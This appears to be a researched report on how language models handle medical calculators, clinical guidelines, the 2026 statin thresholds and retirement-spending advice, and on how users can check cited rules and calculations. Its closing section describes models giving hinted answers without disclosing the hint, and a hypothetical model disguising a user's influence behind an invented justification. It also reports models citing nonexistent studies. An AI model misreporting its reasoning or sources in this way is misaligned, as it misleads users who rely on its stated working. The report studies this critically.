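| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Units | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, race or similar | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Wrong fact extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Each remedy mostly fixes the errors it was meant to fix. Python removes most of the arithmetic errors but doesn't correct a wrong formula. Supplying the formula also prevents most omissions, like the missing 0.85. Neither does much to prevent misreadings of the patient's details, such as taking "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) to mean none.

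Another language model, apparently GPT-4o-mini, scored 65 percent with both remedies, 53 percent without Python, and 26 percent without the formulas.

*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test and also found that, without hints, most failures came from misremembered formulas and rules. The test has 709 tasks in Chinese, and the program that generates the questions lists the patient's facts with their units, so there is little to extract. The best untrained language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, still got only 31.1 percent right. Practice on 10,000 generated questions raised a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 25.4 to 40.8 percent, but most of its answers were still wrong. Supplying the right formula seems to take less work and be more effective than teaching a language model hundreds of them.

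### The same questions with the formula supplied

Krohn-Grimberghe tested this in March 2026. He gave two mid-range language models the MedCalc-Bench questions as usual, then again with the formula or scoring table, the definitions and the expected units in the prompt. He compares the second round to an open-book exam, and points out that no doctor memorises the longer scores either.

| Language model | Questions | Formula from memory | Formula supplied |
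|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% |

The improvement came from the formula. Detailed instructions on how to read the note and lay out the calculation made almost no further difference, raising GLM-4.6V's score by half a point and lowering GLM-4.7's by 1.5.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Both language models could run Python without being told to, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V did so in the first round, which would explain why it beat its successor. The supplied text also specifies which version of a formula the benchmark uses. A language model that correctly recalls the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, but uses it where the 2021 version is required, gets the question wrong, and in the scores this looks like a failure of memory. It is fair to count this as an error from a patient's point of view, because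 the older version gives a different number.

When the models were given the formula, their remaining mistakes were mostly in extracting values and doing arithmetic. GLM-4.7 once calculated 0.9938^53, the age term of CKD-EPI for a person of 53, as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This 0.7 percent error is smaller than the uncertainty in a creatinine test and matters only if several such errors add up.

Stronger language models make fewer of these mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2, with search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong, and it solved 140. If GPT-5.2 also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall score would be 94.7 percent. He attributes 19 of its 58 failures to faults in the benchmark and considers another 10 questions ambiguous. Counting all 29 as correct gives 97.4 percent. Both figures are estimates because GPT-5.2 was not tested on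 the whole benchmark.

### Errors in the official calculators

While preparing these tests, Krohn-Grimberghe compared the benchmark's own programs for all 55 calculators with the original publications and medical reference sites. He found more than 20 errors.

One error was in the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, where the program used 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, that mistake lowers the result by 26 percent, so a true estimate of 60 becomes 44. It would not have changed the 82-year-old woman's result, because 0.7 is the right value for women. In the Charlson index, which predicts survival from a patient's other illnesses, a programmer had typed "liver_diease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it. An opioid conversion table used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches, while the factor in current US guidance is 2.4, which makes a very strong drug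 look 18 times weaker than it is.

Not everything on Krohn-Grimberghe's list is a plain mistake, since he also replaced a liver score with its newer version. He did the audit alone, with a lot of help from language models, but others had found similar faults. The questions that Wang and colleagues removed included a whole set on the risk of blood clots, because the program gave every woman an extra point that the published score reserves for pregnancy and a few related conditions.

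The answer key had a second weakness because it relied on patient facts that GPT-4 had extracted. In one case GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and recorded a value that no living person could have. Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute every answer from the patient note, using web search and Python but without seeing the original answer. The researchers generally kept an answer if at least four copies agreed on it. They conclude that at least 27 percent of the original test answers were probably either wrong or given to questions that couldn't be answered from the note.

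Three doctors then worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves. Their answers matched the recomputed answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10. These cases had especially large disagreements, so the original answers were far more than 20 percent accurate overall. Judged by the doctors' answers, the recomputed answers were also wrong in about a quarter of the 50 cases.

Language models can learn some errors like these when they are rewarded for matching faulty answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, except that one was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. Both started at 28 percent on the doctors' cases, but the first ended at 38 percent and the second at 52 percent.

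The formulas were correct in nearly all these cases. The mistakes were introduced when someone turned the formulas into a program, which people then trusted as much as the formulas. In this case, the mistakes were not caught before publication at a leading conference. A user who asks a language model to "use the official calculator" also relies on someone's programmed version of a formula.

### Programs that do the arithmetic

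Two studies from the autumn of 2026 divide the work between language models and ordinary programs. Ming and colleagues trained small language models to answer each question with a short Python program that contains the formula and the patient's values. After this training, Llama 3-8B scored 55.3 percent, up from 27.1 percent with only a worked example, and Mistral-7B scored 59.7 percent, up from 16.1 percent. Training the same models to give the answer directly raised their scores to only 33.4 and 37.3 percent, so most of the gain came from the programs.

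The gain varied widely. On laboratory formulas, the group that includes kidney function, Mistral-7B got 76 percent right with programs and 19 percent with direct answers. On scores that rate a patient's risk, it got 23 percent with programs and 19 percent with direct answers. The hard part of these scores is deciding from a doctor's note whether each point applies. A program can't help with that, and adding up the points is easy even without a computer.

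Zhong and colleagues separate the two tasks completely. GPT-5.5 writes a calculator for each of the 55 formulas from a published description, tests it on eight example cases, and has up to four rounds to repair it. A small trained language model, Qwen3-8B, then reads each patient note and fills in the calculator's fields, and the calculator computes the answer. This method answered 86.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 69.5 percent when a trained Qwen3-8B had to produce the answers itself.

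The study also shows that recall remains a problem for a much stronger language model. Calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote from memory gave the right answer in 74 percent of cases, even with perfectly extracted facts. This rose to 95 percent with the published descriptions and the repairs. Some of the difference comes from the benchmark's conventions on rounding and format, which the example cases reveal. Zhong and colleagues did not test the descriptions and the repairs separately.

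Of the 146 questions that the full system got wrong, 80 had a wrongly extracted fact. Qwen3-8B filled in more than 97 percent of all fields correctly, but many scores need several facts, and a single wrong one can make the score wrong. In one case, it did not infer high cholesterol from a man's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, so his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

The other 66 errors came from the calculators. In the one that converts between steroid drugs, GPT-5.5's program looked for the word "cortisone" before it looked for "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug, and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 milligrams instead of the answer key's 6.03. The eight example cases had not exposed the mistake.

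A language model that does its own arithmetic makes different mistakes at different times, so asking again may reveal them. A faulty program gives the same wrong answer every time, much like a rule of thumb that doesn't fit the patient, but correcting the program once fixes it for everyone.

### When nobody names the formula

Nearly all these tests specify which calculator to use, but people who ask about a dose seldom do. For the 82-year-old woman, the choice of formula matters more than most errors in applying it.

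*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with 118 tasks in which a doctor describes a clinical problem without naming a score. The language model has to decide which calculators apply, look up the patient's data in a hospital database and do the calculations. It can search the web and run Python. The researchers tested 23 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Even the best had trouble selecting all the right calculators, and they often did the arithmetic themselves instead of using Python.

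Finding the right formula also becomes harder when the question doesn't name it. In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the lookup system from *From Scores to Steps* on questions that describe a clinical goal, such as judging a patient's risk of stroke and bleeding. In the original study, the system had found the right formula almost every time because the question practically contained its name. On the new questions it usually failed, and when one score fed into another it found no valid calculator at all. A system that first rewrote the question in terms of the clinical situation, the facts needed and the purpose did much better.

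None of these studies tests the choice between Cockcroft–Gault and CKD-EPI for a particular drug. Both formulas estimate kidney function from creatinine, and a search for "kidney function" will find either. If the woman asks only whether her usual dose is still safe, a language model first has to ask which drug she takes and find out which estimate its label uses. It also needs her weight for Cockcroft–Gault, though not for CKD-EPI, and she has no reason to mention it.

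## Treatment guidelines and the patients they do not describe

The 82-year-old woman in the last section needed the right dose of one drug. Guidelines are a professional body's published recommendations for treating a whole disease, including which drugs to start, what to measure and how often to see a doctor. They are usually written for a person who has only that disease. Someone with several diseases can ask a language model about each one and get answers that are each correct but don't work together.

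### Five guidelines for one woman

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what happens when a doctor follows every guideline at once for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis (weak bones), osteoarthritis (worn joints) and COPD (a lung disease that makes breathing difficult). In 1999, 21 percent of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, had at least five chronic conditions, as she does. The researchers tried to keep her treatment simple and cheap by choosing generic drugs, the fewest daily doses, and drugs that treated two conditions at once.

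She still ends up with 12 drugs. At 7 in the morning she uses an inhaler and checks her feet and her blood sugar. She takes eight different medicines with breakfast and more at 1 pm and 7 pm, then uses the inhaler again at 11 pm. If she also needs a second inhaler twice a day for breathlessness, that makes 19 doses a day. She also takes a weekly pill for her bones and has to sit upright for half an hour afterward. The guidelines add 14 tasks that don't involve drugs, such as aerobic exercise on most days. At 2005 prices, her drugs cost $406.45 a month, or $4,877 a year, without insurance. The most expensive is omeprazole, at $94 a month, which protects her stomach from naproxen, a painkiller that costs $11 a month.

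Some of the recommendations also work against each other.

| Recommended for | Treatment | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen | Raises blood pressure, weakens her diuretic, and increases the risk of bleeding with aspirin |
| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic | Raises blood sugar a little and may weaken glyburide, one of her diabetes drugs |
| Diabetes | Aspirin | May weaken lisinopril, her other blood pressure drug |
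| Osteoporosis | Calcium | May reduce the blood level of alendronate, her weekly bone drug |
| Osteoporosis | Weight-bearing exercise | May be unsafe if diabetes has badly damaged the nerves in her feet |

Her twelve drugs make 66 pairs, and only 10 of those pairs are drugs for the same disease. Each disease's guideline committee could check all its own recommendations against each other without looking at any of the other 56 pairs.

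Boyd and colleagues read nine guidelines for common chronic diseases. Seven gave advice for patients with one other disease, but only four addressed older people with several diseases, and none discussed the total burden of treatment. Only the diabetes guideline compared the patient's life expectancy with the time a treatment takes to help. Writing a separate guideline for each combination of diseases would be hard, since there are 3,003 ways to have five of the 15 most common chronic diseases.

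The study shows that the plan would be a heavy burden and could cause harm, but because the woman is imaginary, it doesn't show that patients who follow such a plan do worse. Real doctors leave out parts of such plans, and the researchers worried that insurers had begun to discourage this by paying doctors for following single-disease guidelines.

### Guidance for people with several diseases

The American Geriatrics Society responded by warning, in HMP Global Learning Network's *Advancing Evidence-Based Clinical Care for Older Adults With Multimorbidity* (2012), that single-disease guidelines can do complex older patients more harm than good. Several guidelines now cover having many diseases at once, according to *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a report by a working group that Boyd first chaired. *Italian guidelines on management of persons with multimorbidity and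 polypharmacy* contains 14 recommendations, largely about finding the patients at highest risk and fitting care to the individual, but leaves some questions unanswered for lack of evidence. Evidence is lacking partly because trials often exclude people with several diseases, according to *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*.

The World Health Organization and NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service, advise doctors to select and rank treatments by what the patient wants. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* describes this advice and reports that most guidelines still focus on one disease.

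Advice like this gives doctors a method for working out the answer, so it is closer to a calculation from a stated goal than to a rule. A woman who most wants to walk without pain might keep taking the naproxen and accept slightly higher blood pressure. Another, whose mother died of a stroke, might accept more pain to keep her blood pressure down. A language model can repeat all five guidelines to either woman, but it needs information about her priorities to rank the treatments.

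### How much evidence is behind a recommendation

A patient with only one disease fits the reference case better, but the recommendation may rest on little evidence. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which jointly write most US heart guidelines, grade the evidence for each recommendation. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or one large one. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so the groups are otherwise alike. Level B evidence comes from a single trial or studies without randomisation, and level C is expert opinion.

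*Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines* (Tricoci and colleagues, 2009) counted the grades in the guidelines then in force. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) repeated the count and added the European guidelines.

| Evidence | US, 2009 count | US, 2019 count | Europe, 2019 count |
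|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 11.6% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Level B | 42.5% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| Level C | 46.0% | 41.5% | 54.8% |
| Recommendations | 2,711 | 2,930 | 3,399 |

The wording of a recommendation is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. In the 2019 count, only 14.2 percent of the strongest US recommendations, those worded as things doctors should do, were level A. The level A share also varies by subject, from 2 percent for heart valves and heart defects present from birth to 14.5 percent for general cardiology.

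These figures make the guidelines look somewhat weaker than they are. Some recommendations, such as asking a patient with chest pain about their symptoms, will never be tested in a trial. A good trial may also settle one question and raise several others, which adds one level A recommendation and a few weaker ones. Fanaroff and colleagues considered this as a reason the share of level A recommendations had not grown, but found that their number had hardly grown either. The clearest improvement was in recommendations based on opinion alone, whose median share fell from 52 to 37 percent in the 16 US guidelines with an earlier edition to compare.

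The grade gives some idea of how long a recommendation will last. EBSCO's *Expert opinion and low-quality evidence still drive many strong recommendations in cardiology* cites a 2014 finding that recommendations with weaker evidence were more likely to change later. The committees print the grade next to each recommendation, so a language model that quotes a recommendation could easily include its grade.

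### Practices that trials later contradicted

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals among 3,017 trials in three leading journals, or 13 percent. A medical reversal is a practice already in use that a randomised trial found to be no better than doing less or than an older treatment.

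The percentage of reversals depends on which trials are counted. Of those trials, 1,373 tested something new, so they could not be reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24 percent were reversals. But researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so this figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

One of the reversals concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients who had just had a stroke, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings got a clot, compared with 10.5 percent of those who didn't. Adverse events occurred in 5 percent of patients with the stockings and 1 percent of those without. Before that trial, a language model that quoted the guideline correctly would have been recommending something useless and slightly harmful, and it couldn't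 have discovered this by examining the patient's own facts, however carefully.

Other entries on the list are less certain. Systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The researchers found no review for the remaining 78. The list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties, because a trial of 160,921 women found no statistically significant fall in deaths from breast cancer. The screened women had 17 percent fewer such deaths, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more, so a worthwhile benefit is still quite possible.

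### A committee against one doctor

Someone who rejects a poorly supported recommendation still has to decide what to do, usually on the opinion of one doctor or on their own. A committee's opinion should be better than that, and simple algebra gives an idea of how much. Suppose each expert's judgement has an expected squared error of σ², with no bias, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of n experts then has an expected squared error of

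σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the judgments of 20 experts would remove 95 percent of the squared error if their errors were unrelated. But experts who learned from the same textbooks and trials make many of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a little less than half. Most experts shared the error about compression stockings, so a larger committee would not have corrected it.

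Fanaroff and colleagues also cite studies from several areas of cardiology in which following the guidelines improved patients' outcomes. But they describe this as passing on benefits that good trials had already demonstrated, so it supports level A recommendations much more than the 41.5 percent that rely on opinion. The best argument for following those is the indirect one that people who depart from a standard answer often do so for poor reasons, like the clinicians who did worse when they overrode a rule for diagnosing brain disease. A second disease that the guideline leaves out is a good reason to depart from it, much like the professor's broken leg.

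### How the statin threshold went out of date

A well-founded guideline can also go out of date, especially when it combines a formula with a cut-off. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and so reduce the chance of a heart attack or stroke. They help people at low risk less, so a committee has to decide how much risk justifies taking a daily pill. Under the US guidelines of 2013 and 2018, doctors recommended a statin to people aged 40 to 75 whose risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years was at least 7.5 percent.

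The pooled cohort equations calculate cardiovascular risk from facts such as age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. They were based on data from five research studies, and critics had long suspected that they overestimated risk. In 2023, a group from the American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, which draw on larger and more recent data, add kidney function, leave out race, and cover people from age 30.

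Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, applied the old equations and PREVENT to a national health survey. The average ten-year risk was 9.0 percent by the old equations and 4.6 percent by PREVENT. If doctors had adopted PREVENT and kept the 7.5 percent threshold, the number of Americans taking statins or advised to take them would have fallen from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. The researchers estimated that this change, with a smaller one for blood pressure drugs, could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The threshold had been set for the old equations, just as the cut-offs on drug labels were set for an older kidney formula.

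A new guideline replaced the 2018 one in March 2026 and changed both. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the new rules for people without heart disease whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL.

| Ten-year risk by PREVENT | Advice on statins |
|---|---|
| Under 3% | Reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL is 160 or more, or if the 30-year risk is at least 10% |
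| 3% to under 5% | Reasonable after discussion with a doctor |
| 5% to under 10% | Recommended, at moderate intensity or higher |
| 10% or more | Recommended, at high intensity |

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket edition, gives two reasons for the lower thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are 40 to 50 percent lower than the old ones, and in trials statins did more good than harm for people with a ten-year risk of 3 percent or more. The old threshold of 7.5 percent corresponds to between 3.8 and 4.5 percent on the new scale, so the new threshold of 5 percent is slightly stricter, although the number is lower.

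*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with survey data. Changing the equations alone removed 10.4 million people from the group who take a statin or clearly should, and lowering the threshold brought back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. If people for whom a statin is merely reasonable are also counted, the total is 20.8 million higher than under the 2018 guideline. Most of that increase comes from the new rule about 30-year risk.

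The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) gives a second estimate of the increase, nearly 25 million. This estimate covers only adults without heart disease who aren't yet on treatment. It puts the share of them who now qualify for a conversation about statins at 41 percent, up from 26 percent. A journalist could truthfully report that the guideline reduced statin recommendations or that it greatly expanded them, and a language model could repeat either claim.

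The net change differed widely between groups. Among those who take a statin or clearly should, the number of men fell by 3.5 million and the number of women rose by 0.6 million. The share fell by 4.3 percentage points for Black adults and by 1.5 points for White adults, probably because the old equations gave Black patients a higher risk for the same measurements. The share rose by 35 points for people aged 76 to 79, because the old threshold applied only up to age 75.

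### One man under both guidelines

In the 2024 study, the people who would have lost their recommendation had a median age of 63 and a median risk of 10.4 percent by the old equations and 5.3 percent by PREVENT. About 70 percent of them were men. The table shows the advice that a man with exactly these figures and no diabetes or heart disease would get under each combination of equations and thresholds.

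| Equations | 2018 thresholds | 2026 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort, 10.4% | Statin recommended | High-intensity statin recommended |
| PREVENT, 5.3% | Borderline, no firm recommendation | Statin recommended, at moderate intensity or higher |

Both guidelines recommend a statin for him, as long as the equations and thresholds come from the same guideline. If a language model combined PREVENT with the 7.5 percent threshold that websites have repeated since 2013, he might not get one. If it combined the old equations with the new thresholds, he would probably get a stronger drug than he needs.

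The benefits and harms can also be calculated directly, without a threshold. Trials have found that statins prevent roughly a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. At that rate, if 100 men like him took a statin for ten years, it would prevent 2.6 heart attacks or strokes by the old risk estimate and 1.3 by the new one. In their 2024 study, Diao and colleagues assumed that statins also cause about one extra case of diabetes per 100 people over ten years. At a risk of 3 percent, the lowest at which the guideline supports a statin on ten-year risk alone, a statin would prevent 0.75 heart attacks or strokes per 100 people. Taking it may still be worthwhile, since most people would consider a heart attack much worse than a diagnosis of diabetes. But somebody who hates taking pills could sensibly refuse, and they would not learn that from being told only "statin recommended".

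This calculation inherits any error in the risk estimate. Guideline Central lists the use of PREVENT as a recommendation of the strongest class, based on level B evidence without randomised trials. The lack of randomised trials matters less here, because researchers can test a prediction by following people and counting who has a heart attack. An open question from the 2024 study is how well equations built partly on electronic medical records will work elsewhere.

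Ten-year risk can also be the wrong number. A woman of 45 might have a risk of 2 percent over ten years and 12 percent over 30. A statin is reasonable for her under the new guideline, but a language model that calculates only the ten-year figure would tell her not to worry.

A language model whose training text ends before March 2026 can get the new thresholds only by looking them up. A later model's training text includes them, but it also includes 13 years of web pages and exam questions that give 7.5 percent. The studies below test what language models do when the familiar answer doesn't fit the patient. None of them measures the related problem of how often models quote a superseded guideline.

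### When one detail makes the usual answer wrong

The Einstellung effect, a term from psychology, occurs when a familiar method keeps people from seeing that a problem needs a different one. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. Each question looks like a standard exam case but contains a detail that rules out the standard answer.

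In one question, a drowsy man takes two drugs that make bleeding more likely. Doctors would normally worry about bleeding in the brain, but because of an invented condition, this man was born without one. The right answer is to ask for more of his history, but GPT-4o's answer was to reverse the blood thinners because he might have a brain haemorrhage. In another, a boy's blood pressure was measured on an arm that surgeons had partly amputated. OpenAI's o1 identified the reading as unreliable but recommended retaking it on his forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

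The best language models in that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, got 50 and 48 percent right, while five doctors averaged 66 percent. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models by most of the same researchers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did about as well as the doctors. Models that answered without a reasoning step still did poorly.

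The researchers also looked at the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, on which the doctors averaged 36 percent. Over 15 attempts at each question, Claude was reliably right on 11, reliably wrong on five and inconsistent on four, so it evidently doesn't just make the same mistakes as the doctors.

The study included only five doctors, whose average could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent, so it can't establish that Claude is better than they are. The original team put the questions online in early 2025, so some newer language models may have been trained on them. A language model could also learn to spot an absurd detail, such as a patient having no brain, and still overlook an ordinary one, such as a second disease.

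Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used more ordinary details. They built 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. The two stories in a pair are nearly the same, but the second replaces the key evidence, so that the correct diagnosis changes to a similar disease. The measure is

bias trap rate = second stories given the first story's diagnosis / first stories diagnosed correctly,

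where the top line counts only pairs whose first story the language model got right. This separates inflexibility from ignorance, because the language model has already shown that it can recognise the first disease.

Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems. The leading ones diagnosed the first stories well but had high trap rates. More than 35 percent of GPT-5's wrong answers left out the changed evidence. The rest mentioned it but either didn't apply it fully or explained it away to keep the first diagnosis. A user who reads only the conclusion can't tell these failures apart, but one who reads the full answer can easily check whether it mentions the unusual fact.

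The test may be harder than real practice. The researchers chose cases where the two diseases were almost equally likely, and a language model rewrote the stories so that most of the remaining details still fit the first disease. Some of the "errors" may therefore be defensible. But four experienced doctors checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96 percent of them valid.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a similar weakness from a study of 21 language models on 29 published cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the facts, but every one failed more than 80 percent of the time to give an adequate list of the other possibilities. Doctors use that list to decide what to ask next, and it matters most for patients who don't fit the usual description.

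Newer language models still fail in this way, but reasoning has made the failure less common, and the best of them do as well as doctors on mARC. The systems named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The tests also concern diagnosis and emergencies, where one detail decides the answer. Boyd's patient presents a different kind of problem, because none of her five guidelines is plainly wrong for her and the problems appear only when someone combines them. Researchers could easily test how a language model handles this by giving it her five conditions, once together and once in separate conversations, and comparing the number of drugs and conflicts in the resulting plans.

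## Checking a quoted rule and checking a calculation

The studies in the last section graded language models against an answer key. Patients and savers don't have one, so they have to judge an answer from what is on the screen and what they can look up. An answer's verifiability is how easily they can do this. A quoted rule and a calculation need different checks because they can be wrong in different ways.

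### One retiree and two answers

Suppose a 64-year-old woman has $600,000, all in bonds, and wants it to last until she is 94. One language model tells her that she can spend $24,000 a year because the Trinity study found 4 percent to be safe. Another assumes a return of 2 percent above inflation and calculates that she can spend $26,790 a year.

She can ask four questions about the quoted rule.

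| Question | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. Three finance professors published it in 1998. |
| Does it support the claim? | Largely. With at least half the money in stocks, 4 percent lasted 30 years in 95 percent or more of past periods. |
| Is it current? | The data end in 1995, but Morningstar's figure for December 2026 is close, at 4.1 percent. |
| Does its reference case fit her? | The 30 years fit, but the investments don't. With no stocks, the money lasted in only 20 percent of past periods. |

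The first three checks take a few minutes of searching, and the rule more or less passes them. The fourth matters most, but she would think of it only if she already knew that the mix of investments made a difference.

To check the calculation, she can type one line into a spreadsheet:

=PMT(2%, 30, -600000)

PMT is a built-in function for loan payments, and it does the same calculation as the withdrawal formula for the 4 percent rule. It returns $26,790, so the arithmetic is correct. The savings and the 30 years are her own figures. She can test the formula on a case she can do in her head. With a return of 0 percent, it should give $600,000 divided by 30, or $20,000, and it does. Then she can change the assumed return, which gives $23,249 at 1 percent and $30,612 at 3 percent.

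Even these checks can miss something. PMT assumes that she takes the money at the end of each year, and taking it at the start lowers the answer to $26,265. The problem is worse if a language model uses 5 percent, a believable return on bonds before inflation. The answer is then $39,031, and the spreadsheet gives the same figure, but that is a fixed number of dollars. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and she raises her spending to match, the money runs out after about 19 years, when she is 83.

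A working link shows that somebody published the rule, but the user still has to find out whether it fits her. She can easily repeat arithmetic that is shown to her, but the mistake may be in an assumption she doesn't think to question.

### Links that work and claims they don't support

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, point out that a citation in a health answer often shows only whether the source exists. They describe SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in Nature Communications, which tested whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. Answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model had looked up sources before answering.

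*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 14 language models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links in response to questions from a set of 130. The researchers then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts attributed to it. The table shows five of the results.

| Language model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
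|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who opens a link and sees a page about retirement spending has confirmed what the first two columns measure but learned little about the third. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported facts from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

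The method probably makes citations look somewhat worse than they are. When a link came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link. The language model that did the grading counted uncertain cases as unsupported. An unsupported claim can still be true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with varying results. In one, accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In the other, the best system reached 65 percent on citation quality.

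Even when most cited facts are supported by their sources, many answers contain at least one bad citation. If each fact independently has a 94 percent chance of being supported, an answer with ten cited facts has a 54 percent chance of being fully supported. At 77 percent per fact, that falls to 7 percent. It makes sense to start by checking the fact that the decision depends on, such as the withdrawal rate.

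Some cited sources don't exist. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had two language models draft updates to a cancer guideline. The drafts looked plausible, but GPT cited 12 invented studies and gave the wrong data for real ones 15 times. Both models also tended to overstate the evidence, for example by calling modest effects "practice-changing". Invented studies are the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing, while catching an overstated effect requires reading the study.

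Language models also give users little help in judging whether an answer is current. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* rated ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on questions about fasting with kidney disease. Both scored above 4 out of 5 overall, but only 2.9 and 3.0 on making clear when the information was produced. For a rule like the statin threshold, which changed in March 2026, whether the advice is right can depend on that date.

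### Stated reasoning and what produced the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it records how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually check this by looking for inconsistent behaviour, because the process inside a language model is hard to interpret directly.

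In one common test, the question includes a hint that points to a particular answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which language models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. It also covers a 2026 study in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

More reassuringly, the same review reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the language model needs it to do the task well. A model is more likely to need reasoning for a sum with several steps than for a question with a familiar answer, so its written working is probably more trustworthy for a calculation than for the justification of a quoted rule. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which language models trained to reason were much more faithful than others, although the comparison tested only hints that exploit a model's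 tendency to agree with the user. Another study it cites suggests that the internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text users see.

Suppose the retiree mentions that her brother spends 5 percent of his savings, which for her would be $30,000. The language model might then choose a return of 2.85 percent, which gives almost exactly that amount, and justify it with a sentence about bond yields. The working would not show her that her brother's figure had influenced the choice, but she could see the 2.85 percent, replace it with 2 percent, and find that the answer falls by about $3,200.

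*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, whether the reader can use an explanation to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding how far to trust a system over time.

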